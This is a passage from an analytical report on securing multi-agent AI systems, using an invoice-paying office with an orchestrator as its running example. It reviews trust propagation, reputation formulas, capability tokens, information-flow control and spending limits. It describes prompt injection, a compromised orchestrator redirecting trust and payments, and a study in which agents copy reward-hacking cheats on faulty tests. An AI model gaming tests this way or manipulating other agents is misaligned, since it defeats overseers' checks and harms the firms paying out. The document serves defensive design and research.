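On the safety questions, the better model corrected nearly all the other agents when it was in the centre. It helped very little from an outer position, because its answers could reach the other outer agents only through a weaker model. The difference in maths was much smaller, perhaps because the weaker model already solved most of the problems. Zheng and colleagues describe such systems as robust even when faulty agents occupy critical positions, which fits the maths results but not the safety results. Each task had only ten questions,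 so the exact figures mean little. A central agent that deliberately deceived the others would probably do more harm than one that was just less capable.

Zhou and colleagues' results appear to contradict Huang and colleagues' preference for hierarchies. Under communication faults, with no agent compromised, the system Zhou's team calls flat completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential system and 3.2% for the hierarchical system. The difference came from how the agents were connected. In the hierarchical system, the worker sent its evidence to a supervisor by a single route. The flat system was a chain with an extra route that took the worker's evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision.

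The extra route helped only when the worker had already produced the evidence. If a fault removed that evidence on its way to the next agent, the flat system's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. If the fault came before the worker had produced the evidence, the difference was less than one point. Using a different model recovered at most 4.5% of failed runs, while the flat layout recovered between 19.3% and 27.0%.

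The studies agree once we account for what failed in each. A sound leader can filter out a subagent's errors if it has another answer to compare, as the leaders in Huang and colleagues' study did. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had no second source, so it could not recover evidence that never reached it. A faulty leader spreads its own errors because the subagents take their tasks from it, and it may also block their corrections. The invoice office has only one ledger agent, so its orchestrator has no second answer to compare, and every message passes through the orchestrator, so a faulty one could block corrections.

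A second source therefore protects the office from a compromised orchestrator only if its messages bypass the orchestrator. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of recovery methods, the flat system succeeded in all 18 runs when one source of evidence remained intact, and in no runs when the fault reached every route. A second ledger agent that reported to the same orchestrator would help if the first were faulty, but a compromised orchestrator could ignore both. A message sent directly from the ledger agent to the payments agent would still get through.

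### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Subagents can also influence one another through shared files or a common record of past work, and the reach calculation leaves this influence out. Bad behaviour can spread this way even if nobody has attacked the system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which agents cheat to pass an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in how the system grades work.

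Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written specially for the test and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

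When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. The agents ran on the same model and had the same rule against cheating, so testing each agent on its own would have missed most of the problem.

The word "accepted" caused much of the copying. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Rejected cheats also led agents to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents a working method as well as permission, since even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

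This gives the orchestrator another way to influence its subagents. In the invoice office, it could mark a payment that has no purchase order as approved and include it in the record it gives the ledger agent. Vaid's labels mostly came from an automatic check, so the experiments do not show how agents would respond to an orchestrator's approval. An uncompromised orchestrator might also do this just by recording that a payment went through.

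Vaid tested how far cheating could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. The networks had no orchestrator, and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent had orders to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying explains only part of this, because seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

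Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they do not show how often one would appear in practice. In one experiment without a supplied cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The main cause was a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents writing mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven statement trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

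How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of Vaid's tests, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% did when it was already recorded as accepted. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

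Starting a new conversation also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the invoice office's agents developed a similar habit, restarting them would probably remove most of it, provided that the accepted shortcut was no longer in the shared record.

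## Passing trust from one agent to another

The payments agent in the invoice office never sees an email or a supplier's record. It gets its information about a payment from the orchestrator, which usually got it from another agent. Trust propagation is a way of calculating how much trust should remain after these handovers. Designers apply it to messages, basing trust in a message on the path it took. A rule might then stop a payment because the account number first appeared on a stranger's web page. Designers also apply it to agents, basing trust in each one on which others recommend it. A rule based on these recommendations might stop the same payment because no reliable agent recommends the one that supplied the number.

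### Three rules for a relayed message

Suppose the office lets the mail reader follow links, and an invoice links to a web page with new bank details for the paper supplier. The mail reader reports the details to the orchestrator, which puts them in a payment order. The designer has given web pages a trust score of 0.1, the mail reader 0.6 and the orchestrator 0.95. The payments agent acts only on messages that score at least 0.7.

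| Rule | Calculation | Trust in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit the last sender's score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Take the lowest score on the path | min(0.1, 0.6, 0.95) | 0.1 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.95 | 0.057 |

Inheritance is the only rule that lets the order through. A harness follows it by default if it records who sent a message but not where the contents came from, and the result is the simplest form of trust laundering.

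The product falls with every relay, even when each agent passes the message on correctly. Suppose the ledger agent, with a score of 0.8, truthfully confirms an account, and the confirmation passes through three agents that score 0.95 each. The product is 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 0.69, which is too low for the payments agent to accept. The minimum stays at 0.8, but it doesn't reflect how many weak agents handled a message, so the score is the same after one agent at 0.6 as after five. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that an agent relays a claim correctly and the agents' errors are independent, but agents that run on the same model probably make many of the same errors.

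Both of the stricter rules have a problem with invoices, which all start outside the company. If bank details from a stranger can never score above 0.1, the office can never pay a new supplier. Somebody must be able to raise the score after a check, for example when the finance manager telephones the supplier. The harness can then treat the confirmed account as a new message from the finance manager. But if the orchestrator can also declare that a check has taken place, a compromised orchestrator can raise any score, and the minimum rule becomes no stricter than inheritance.

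The harness also has to track what an order was based on. A model rewords and combines what it reads, so nobody can reliably tell which sentence of an order came from which source. The cautious assumption is that the order depends on everything in the orchestrator's context. One web page then lowers the trust in every later order to 0.1 until the orchestrator starts a new conversation. Information-flow limits, which use such trust labels to block particular actions, face the same problem.

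### Orders that start with the orchestrator

Now suppose the orchestrator is compromised and makes up the harmful order itself. The path contains one sender, with a score of 0.95, so inheritance, the minimum and the product all give 0.95. The record of the order's origin is accurate but doesn't help, because all the other agents trust the orchestrator.

How much this matters depends on how the compromise happened. If a web page took over the orchestrator earlier in the same conversation, a harness that labels everything afterwards as 0.1 will still stop the order under the minimum rule. The harness will not stop the order if someone has swapped the orchestrator's model, if its memory contains a false note saved without a label, or if its own aims are faulty. In those cases, only lowering the 0.95 would help, and that requires evidence about the agent rather than the message.

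### EigenTrust

One source of such evidence is the opinion of other agents. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) gives a three-step calculation for combining these opinions in file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some supply fakes.

1. Each member i counts its satisfactory downloads from each other member j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives s_ij.
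2. It sets negative results to zero and divides by the total, so that its opinions add up to 1: c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0). Every member thus has the same amount of trust to hand out, and a malicious one can't help its friends by giving them enormous ratings.
3. Each member's overall score t_i is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it, plus a share of base trust p_i:

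t_i = (1 − a)(c_1i t_1 + c_2i t_2 + … + c_ni t_n) + a p_i.

The constant a sets how much weight the base trust has, which goes to a few members that the designers trust in advance, such as the network's founders. Since the scores depend on one another, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the third step until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members. A member's score is the share of time a walker would spend there while following recommendations from member to member and occasionally jumping to one of the members trusted in advance.

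In simulations where 40% of the members were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. About 5% would have been fake anyway because of honest members' mistakes. The founders were essential to this result. Kamvar and colleagues found that without them, members of a malicious group could greatly raise their own scores by recommending only each other, because a walker who entered the group would never leave.

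### The direction of the matrix

Balija, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Fabric*, propose a similar rule for AI agents that belong to different owners and find each other over the internet. They model it on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links that point to them, and write it as

T = αWT + (1 − α)e.

Here T is the list of scores, e is the base trust, and α is the damping factor, which corresponds to 1 − a in EigenTrust. The entry w_ij of the matrix W is the trust that agent i places in agent j, and each row sums to 1.

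As printed, this formula calculates an agent's score from the scores of the agents it trusts, when it should use the scores of the agents that trust it. If all agents have the same base trust, they all end up with the same score, because the average of equal numbers is that same number. If base trust is unequal, an agent can raise its score by declaring trust in a high-scoring agent. For example, if an orchestrator O has all the base trust and divides its own trust equally between agents A and B, which both trust only O, then A scores 0.459 when α is 0.85. A newcomer that no agent trusts gets the same score as soon as it declares that it trusts O.

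Swapping the matrix's rows and columns, as EigenTrust does, fixes this and gives the newcomer a score of zero. Balija and colleagues make a similar mistake in a simpler score, which they describe as the average trust an agent receives but write as the average it gives. Both are probably errors of notation, since the description of PageRank is clear enough, but a programmer who copied the formulas would build a system that rewards agents for rating others highly.

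### A hub that redirects trust

With the direction corrected, the same three agents show what a compromised orchestrator can do to a reputation system. A and B still trust only O, and O still divides its trust equally. The damping factor is 0.85, and this time all three have equal base trust, so each receives 0.15 / 3 = 0.05. Using each agent's letter for its score,

O = 0.85(A + B) + 0.05
A = 0.85 × 0.5 × O + 0.05
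B = 0.85 × 0.5 × O + 0.05.

An attacker then takes over O and has it give all its trust to A.

| Agent | Score when O divides its trust equally | Score when O trusts only A |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| A | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| B | 0.257 | 0.050 |

The compromised orchestrator, O, has nearly doubled A's score and reduced B's to its base trust. O's own score has not changed, because A and B send all their trust back to it. Adding their two equations gives A + B = 0.85 × O + 0.1, so O's score is the same however it divides its trust. An operator who watched only that score would see no change. In the invoice office, B could be the ledger agent that keeps objecting to false accounts, and A a more compliant agent that the orchestrator has brought in to replace it.

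The base trust determines how far B's trust can fall. If the designers give all of the base trust to O because of its role, B's trust starts at 0.230 and drops to zero. If they give all of it to B, B's trust stays at or above 0.150 whatever O does. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no member trusted in advance must belong to a malicious group. Static role-based trust automatically makes the orchestrator one of these members, so a designer would do better to reserve the base trust for agents whose job is to check others.

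In EigenTrust, A and B would withdraw their trust from O only after bad experiences with O itself, and a compromised orchestrator can go on giving them good work. Kamvar and colleagues simulated much the same strategy with members they call malicious spies, which supply only genuine files and use the reputation they earn to recommend partners that supply fakes. To spread 5,000 fakes this way, the attackers had to upload about 400 genuine files. They had to upload more than 1,000 when every malicious member instead mixed fakes with genuine files. EigenTrust still did better than choosing sources at random, but it never exposed the spies, because they never supplied a bad file.

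As a further safeguard, EigenTrust has other members calculate each member's score and settles disagreements by majority vote. An office that used such scores should likewise have the harness calculate them, not the orchestrator. That would prevent false arithmetic, but it would not have protected B, whose score fell because the formula correctly processed a false opinion from O.

### When trust carries over

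EigenTrust assumes, as Kamvar and colleagues state, that members who supply honest files are also likely to give honest opinions of others. The spies succeed because a member can supply honest files and still give dishonest opinions. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes functional trust, which is trust in someone to do a job, from referral trust, which is trust in someone to recommend a person for it. If Alice needs her car repaired, she might have referral trust in Bob, who knows about cars, while Bob has functional trust in Eric, a mechanic who has served him well.

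Trust is transitive if Alice's trust in Bob and Bob's trust in Eric together mean that Alice trusts Eric. Jøsang holds that trust is transitive only under certain conditions, one of which is that the purpose stays the same. If Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either task. Similarly, the payments agent may have good reason to trust its orchestrator to decide which invoice comes next, but that is no reason to accept the orchestrator's choice of who checks the bank details.

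Jøsang also wants recommendations to be based on first-hand experience. Otherwise the ledger agent and the orchestrator might each recommend the mail reader because the other does, although neither has checked the mail reader's work. He allows an exception for methods such as PageRank, which divide each party's influence among those it recommends.

Even an honest recommendation for the right purpose can mislead. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always served him well. Carol treats Bob well because she wants to go out with him, so Alice gets worse service, even though Bob was right to trust Carol himself. An outside agent could create the same problem deliberately by giving the orchestrator accurate answers during a trial period and giving worse answers to the subagents that use it later.

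A more serious objection is that transitive trust takes decisions away from the person who bears the risk. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, use the term "unintensional transitivity" for cases where one party can add to another's trust assumptions without the other's consent or even knowledge. If trust always carried over and Alice trusted Bob, she would also be trusting any thief Bob decided to trust. Christianson sees this in the certification authorities that vouch for encryption keys on the internet. When authorities vouch for each other in a hierarchy, a user who wants to check one stranger's key has to trust the entire hierarchy. An orchestrator that can create subagents or hire outside ones puts the payments agent in a similar position, because the orchestrator's orders may depend on agents the payments agent doesn't know about.

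Christianson separates trust from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. But she does not need to trust Carol if she can check the result. In his example, Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software after Carol has run the required tests. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them if she has the skill.

This distinction matters more to the invoice office than whether trust is transitive. A designer can declare that the payments agent does not trust the orchestrator's sources, but if the agent acts on their information when it pays, the money is just as much at risk. Asking the ledger agent directly reduces the risk by replacing some of the trust with a check. Christianson would rather design systems that need less trust than try to supply more of it, as reputation systems do. His approach seems sounder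 for a system with one powerful hub, since the hub can distort every reputation that passes through it.

### Sending blame upward

In the three-agent example, O could recommend a bad agent without losing anything. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) proposes a way to penalize O. KYA (Know Your Agents) is open-source software that keeps a trust score from 0 to 100 for every person, agent and automated service in a system. When a subagent breaks a rule, the software takes points from the orchestrator that delegated the work.

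Every agent starts with a score of 50. A score of 75 or more counts as trusted, 40 to 74 as neutral, 15 to 39 as risky, and anything below 15 as blocked. Lost points return gradually. The table shows how many violations by subagents move an orchestrator from its starting score into the risky and blocked groups.

| What the subagent does | Points lost each time | Orchestrator risky after | Orchestrator blocked after |
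|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to use a tool outside its permitted list | 3 | 4 violations | 12 violations |
| Leaks data | 10 | 2 violations | 4 violations |
| Tries to reach another customer's data | 15 | 1 violation | 3 violations |

Quadri tested the rule on a simulated bank in which an orchestrator and three subagents process loan applications. The attack, rebuilt from another team's published description, starts with a compromised subagent and spreads through an orchestrator that breaks no rules itself. The software classed the orchestrator as risky at the fourth violation and as blocked at the twelfth. These counts follow from subtraction, since 50 − 4 × 3 is 38 and 50 − 12 × 3 is 14. The test shows that the software assigns blame as intended, but not whether four and twelve violations are sensible thresholds. Quadri acknowledges that the weights come from expert judgement rather than data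 on real incidents.

KYA also raises an orchestrator's separate risk rating before the orchestrator runs if it delegates to risky agents. Quadri argues that the defence needs both this advance rating and the running deductions. But with only the running deductions switched on, the orchestrator still became risky at the fourth violation, so the advance rating made no difference to that result.

In the simulation, the orchestrator lost trust even though it was not the compromised agent, which may be unfair. There is a case for holding it responsible anyway, as a company holds a manager responsible for a team. If only subagents lost points, a compromised orchestrator could carry out attacks through them without losing any points itself. But the rule also lets someone who controls only the mail reader get the invoice office's orchestrator rated as blocked by making three attempts to reach another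 company's data.

It is unclear what would happen next. Quadri explains that the checks that approve or refuse actions do not use the record of misbehaviour, so that past faults don't stop legitimate work. "Blocked" may therefore only warn the operator, without stopping anything. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the subagent loses points. In the description of the rule, only the orchestrator loses them, but in a worked example both do. Deducting points from both is better, because otherwise the compromised mail reader would keep a perfect record.

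Blame can pass from a subagent to the orchestrator only if the system registers a violation, and it would not register the fraud that most threatens the office. Subagents can put a false account on file and then pay it using only the tools on their lists, so no points would move between agents and the orchestrator's score would stay at 50. Scoring agents on their own records raises the same difficulty of deciding what counts as bad behaviour.

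### Scores that cross a company boundary

All these calculations assume that whoever uses a score can find out where it came from. Within one company, the harness can look up the messages behind it. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that a score may lose its meaning when it passes to another company.

One example is a personal assistant agent that helps a user rent a flat. It pays a holding deposit and then delegates the paperwork to the letting agency's agent. The assistant has permission to pay up to a set limit and to send certain documents. It can pass these permissions on safely because existing protocols can cryptographically record what the user authorised and narrow it at each step. The assistant may also have estimated how likely an action is to match what the user wants, but that estimate is a judgement based on a conversation the agency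 has never seen.

If the assistant sends the agency a bare score, such as 0.9, the agency's agent has three options. It can accept the number, and with it another company's standards. It can make its own estimate, which takes a lot of work and is often impossible without the user's original words. Or it can ask for the evidence, which could mean handing one company's private conversations to another. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver accepts it naively, because the number looks like a fact that somebody has checked, while an agent without a score knows it must judge for itself. They conjecture, but do not prove, that companies cannot transfer such trust without also transferring the data behind it.

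Much of the argument depends on the condition about naive acceptance. A careful receiver could ignore or discount the number and be no worse off than without it. The claim is about how engineers and agents behave, which Bhatia and Neuman do not measure. The TrustFork experiments give it some indirect support, since harm increased when the harness verified the subagents' model labels.

Bhatia and Neuman suggest sending a cryptographic summary that conveys the evidence without revealing the conversation, or else dropping the score. They do not know whether such a summary is possible. A summary with enough detail to be useful might not keep the conversation private.

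Another reply is that the receiver could learn from experience how reliable a sender's scores are. People use weather forecasts without seeing the data behind them, because they can compare past forecasts with the weather. If nine in ten of the assistant's actions scored at 0.9 turned out well, the agency could treat that score as a 90% chance of a good outcome. Bhatia and Neuman object that nobody can observe afterwards what a user intended. A user who doesn't complain may only be tolerant, or may not have noticed a problem. This objection is strong for scores about intentions but weaker for claims about facts. If an outside agent tells the invoice office that an account belongs to the paper supplier, the supplier will eventually report whether the money arrived.

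That suggests replacing the score with narrower statements that the receiver can check. The assistant could send a signed record that the user approved a deposit of a specific amount to a specific agency at 10.14 that morning. The record reveals little of the conversation, and the agency's agent can compare it with the payment it is handling. The agent still has to trust the assistant's company not to sign false records, but it no longer has to rely on that company's opinion of what the user wanted.

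## Capping what a trusted agent can do

A signed record that a user approved one deposit also limits what can be paid, because the letting agency's agent can refuse any payment that doesn't match it. A cap on authority likewise holds no matter how much the other agents trust whoever gave the order. A designer can therefore assume that the orchestrator is fully trusted and fully compromised, and calculate how much harm it could still do.

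### Three permissions for one action

The simplest cap is an intersection. Let U be the set of actions that the user's task needs, G the actions that the orchestrator has granted for this step, and R the actions in the subagent's role. The harness carries out an action x only if it is in all three:

x ∈ U ∩ G ∩ R.

Suppose the finance manager's task for the day is to pay invoices into accounts already on file.

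| Request | In the task (U)? | In the grant (G)? | In the role (R)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent pays an account on file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Payments agent sends a second payment when the orchestrator granted one | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Mail reader sends a transfer | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Ledger agent changes a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

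G protects the office only from a compromised subagent, because a compromised orchestrator can grant any permission. R adds little, because an orchestrator that can't get a transfer from the mail reader can ask the payments agent. U protects against a compromised orchestrator by limiting its effective permissions to what the task needs, instead of everything its subagents can do. The orchestrator can then have the ledger agent record false bank details before a payment only on the few days a year when the manager's task includes a change of bank details.

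The intersection applies to one action at a time, so a payment to an account on file passes even if the office paid the same invoice yesterday. U also has to change with every task, which ordinary access control handles badly. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) argues that the permissions in today's login standards are too coarse and too static for agents that exist briefly and delegate to one another.

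### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

A harness that runs every agent can work out the intersection itself. If the tool belongs to another company, such as a bank, the request has to carry the permission, as it can with Hardy's capability tokens. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of these tokens for cloud services. The holder can add restrictions, called caveats, and pass on the narrower token without contacting the service that issued it.

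The method uses an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the invoice office's bank issues a token using its secret key K:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token's serial number)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee is on the approved list")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount is at most €500")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "payee is the paper supplier").

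Each code is the key for the next. The office's administrator adds the caveats about the list and the amount, then gives the orchestrator the token with the code s₂. The orchestrator adds the caveat about the paper supplier and passes the token to the payments agent with s₃. When a payment arrives, the bank recalculates the chain from K, checks that the last code matches s₃, and checks the payment against every caveat. The orchestrator can't remove the €500 limit because it would need s₁, which it has never seen and can't derive from s₂.

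A caveat can also require fresh proof from someone else. In one example from Birgisson and colleagues, the owner of a private photograph emails a link that works only for people who can prove they belong to a group run by an unrelated service. The office could add a caveat requiring proof of approval from an app on the finance manager's phone.

Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it within its caveats, so a token should expire quickly, in some cases within seconds. Caveats also don't track how often a token has been used, so an orchestrator with a €500 token could use it forty times unless the bank kept a tally. Finally, the protection depends on keeping the original, wider token away from the orchestrator. If the administrator left it in a store shared by all the agents, like the one in Anthropic's multi-agent product, a compromised orchestrator could use it and ignore the narrow one.

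### Labels that fall when an agent reads

A token limits what its holder can do, but it doesn't matter to the token who suggested the action. Kenneth Biba, a computer security researcher, dealt with that problem in the 1970s by giving every program and file an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower, and it can change only things at or below its own level. If i(p) is the program's level and i(f) is the file's, then reading sets

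i(p) ← min(i(p), i(f)),

and the program can afterwards write to a file g only if i(g) ≤ i(p).

This applies the minimum rule for relayed messages to what an agent may do rather than to how much others believe it. It has the same drawback, because one report on a stranger's email would stop the orchestrator from ordering payments for the rest of the conversation.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses much the same principle but tries to keep the orchestrator from reading the stranger's text at all. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system labels every message and tool result as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is. Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential action, such as sending money, only if the action and its inputs are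 trusted, though a designer can relax this for particular inputs.

Applied to the invoice office, FIDES would handle an invoice in these steps:

1. The mail reader fetches the invoice. The software labels it untrusted, stores the text in a variable and shows the orchestrator only the variable's name, so the orchestrator's own label stays at trusted.
2. The orchestrator needs to know who sent the invoice. It has a separate model, which has no tools, read the variable and choose one name from the list of suppliers.
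3. The software labels the answer as untrusted, but also records that it is one choice from a fixed list. The office's policy can accept such an answer, because a list of 60 suppliers leaves no room for a stranger's instructions.
4. The orchestrator orders the payment to that supplier, using the account on file.

How much a stranger can influence depends as much on the question as on the format of the answer. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept a yes-or-no answer, since it carries only one bit. That is reasonable if the question is whether the invoice is in English, but not if it is whether to pay the invoice, because an attacker needs only one bit to get it paid. In the steps above, a hidden instruction can at worst use the answer to send the payment to the wrong supplier on the list.

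FIDES also labels data with the people allowed to read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES blocks any tool call that would send the data to anyone else. This would stop an orchestrator from sending suppliers' bank details in the reference lines of one-cent transfers, because the payee isn't among the permitted readers. An observer who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, can still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would block too much ordinary work.

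The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with prompt injections hidden in the material. With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every injection. It also completed more tasks on average than a basic agent using the same model, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Attacks still worked when the researchers switched the policy checks off, so hiding text in variables didn't provide the security by itself. Without the checks, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

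These results apply to an orchestrator that text from an outsider might take control of. Costa and colleagues assume that the model and its standing instructions are trustworthy, so if someone replaced the model, a fraudulent order it made up would carry a trusted label. The limits on who may read data would still hold, because they depend on where the orchestrator sends the data, not why.

### AGENTCAP's gate

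Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine tokens with checks on where information came from. They place a gate between the agents and their tools, which the agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An agent has no lasting permission to use anything. For each action it must request a token and state a purpose, and the gate issues the token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

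1. The system has not suspended the agent.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. Sensitive details, such as a payee, come from an acceptable source.
4. The stated purpose is one that the policy allows for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after suspicious behaviour, is high enough.
6. The agent already holds tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others held in the same session.

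In their example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must first have obtained permission to check the balance, and its stated purpose must be to pay a bill or send a payment. A second program checks the token just before the tool runs. The agent can lie about its purpose, so the stated purpose only prevents it from using the token for a different one.

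The check on sources is less strict than the one in FIDES. It rejects a payee's account that appears only in a stranger's email, but accepts the account if it also appears in trusted material, such as the user's instructions. So the office could pay an invoice from an email if the account matched the supplier's record. But if the ledger agent had copied the stranger's account into that record last month, the record would now count as trusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking across sessions and in long-term memory for future work. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues' design at least stores a source and a trust score with every memory entry, which such a check could examine.

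An orchestrator can pass a token on to a subagent in the same session. If b is the number of uses left, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed, the subagent's token must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

while the action and the resource stay the same. The rule for d guarantees that every chain of handovers ends. The rule for b compares each subagent's token with the orchestrator's, not the sum of all the tokens handed out. An orchestrator with ten uses could give five subagents ten each, which makes 50 in total, unless the gate also counts them against the original ten. Since the resource can't change, the orchestrator also can't narrow a general payment token to one supplier, as it could with a macaroon.

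### What the gate stopped

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the gate on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completed during attacks, and how many percentage points the gate took off task completion when nobody was attacking.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding, no gate | With gate | Tasks completed under attack, no gate | With gate | Cost without attacks |
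|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 2.0 |

The GPT-4o results are more informative about a compromised orchestrator than GPT-5.4's impressive zeros. Some of the attacks that got past the gate only required the agent to write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. The others exploited gaps in the policy, such as an unlisted sensitive detail or an unlabelled field of untrusted text. The gate is no stricter for a better model, so GPT-5.4 probably avoided those attacks by declining to attempt them. An orchestrator working for an attacker would attempt them and could search for more. The benchmark attacks were not designed to evade the gate, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and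 Gao plan to test attackers who adapt to it. They ran each test only once.

The benchmarks measure single agents, so the evidence about delegation comes from much smaller tests. In these, the gate rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session. In another small test, it blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler system that limited only how long permissions lasted and how many times they could be used let eight calls through before the limit on uses was reached.

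The work a gate blocks when there is no attack matters more to an office than the work it blocks during one, because most days have no attack. In the worst case, a gate stopped 7.2 percentage points of tasks. If it stopped the same share of payments, about three of the office's forty daily payments would need a person's help.

### Limits on money

None of the gate's seven conditions tracks the total paid out in a day, and an agent can request a new token after using the last one. The office therefore also needs spending limits. Suppose its European branch pays 40 small invoices a day, averaging €120 each, and the harness refuses any payment over €500 and any after the fortieth each day. A captured orchestrator can still take 40 × €500 = €20,000 a day, about four times what the branch normally spends, or €440,000 in 22 working days.

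The branch could then add a daily limit of €6,000, a list of approved payees, and a rule that each supplier gets at most one payment a day.

| Limits in force | Most that can leave in a day | Most that can reach the fraudster in a day |
|---|---|---|
| €500 per payment, 40 payments | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| The same, plus €6,000 a day | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| The same, plus payee list, fraudster not on it | €6,000 | €0 |
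| The same, but fraudster controls one listed account | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| The same, plus one payment per supplier a day | €6,000 | €500 |

The payee list changes the kind of harm more than the amount. If every payee is genuine, a captured orchestrator can only overpay honest suppliers, and the office can ask for most of that money back. If the fraudster controls one listed account, the list doesn't block payments to it, and the limit of one payment per supplier becomes the most useful rule. Even with that limit, the fraudster could take €500 a day, or €11,000 in 22 working days. A patient attacker would take less than €500 each time and rely on the finance manager not noticing.

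The orchestrator also must not be able to change the list. If the harness uses the supplier records as its list, the orchestrator can have the ledger agent add the fraudster to them. The office needs a separate list that only the finance manager can change. This restores the separation of duties that the role table had lost, because the orchestrator can't command the finance manager. A rule against combining two permissions in one session would not be enough, because the orchestrator could change the record on Monday and order the payment on Tuesday.

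Spending limits don't stop a compromised orchestrator from withholding payments that the office should make. It can leave forty genuine invoices unpaid without exceeding any limit.

### Approval for what nobody can undo

Some actions are too rare or too serious for a fixed limit. *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026) proposes four levels of control. For low-risk actions, the system only keeps a log. It checks medium-risk actions for anything unusual and holds high-risk ones until a person approves them. Potentially catastrophic actions need approval from two people, or from one person and two independent agents. Huang considers reversibility the most important test of risk, ahead of cost and the number of people affected. An agent that exceeds its budget of money, calls or records must stop for human review, whatever the level of risk.

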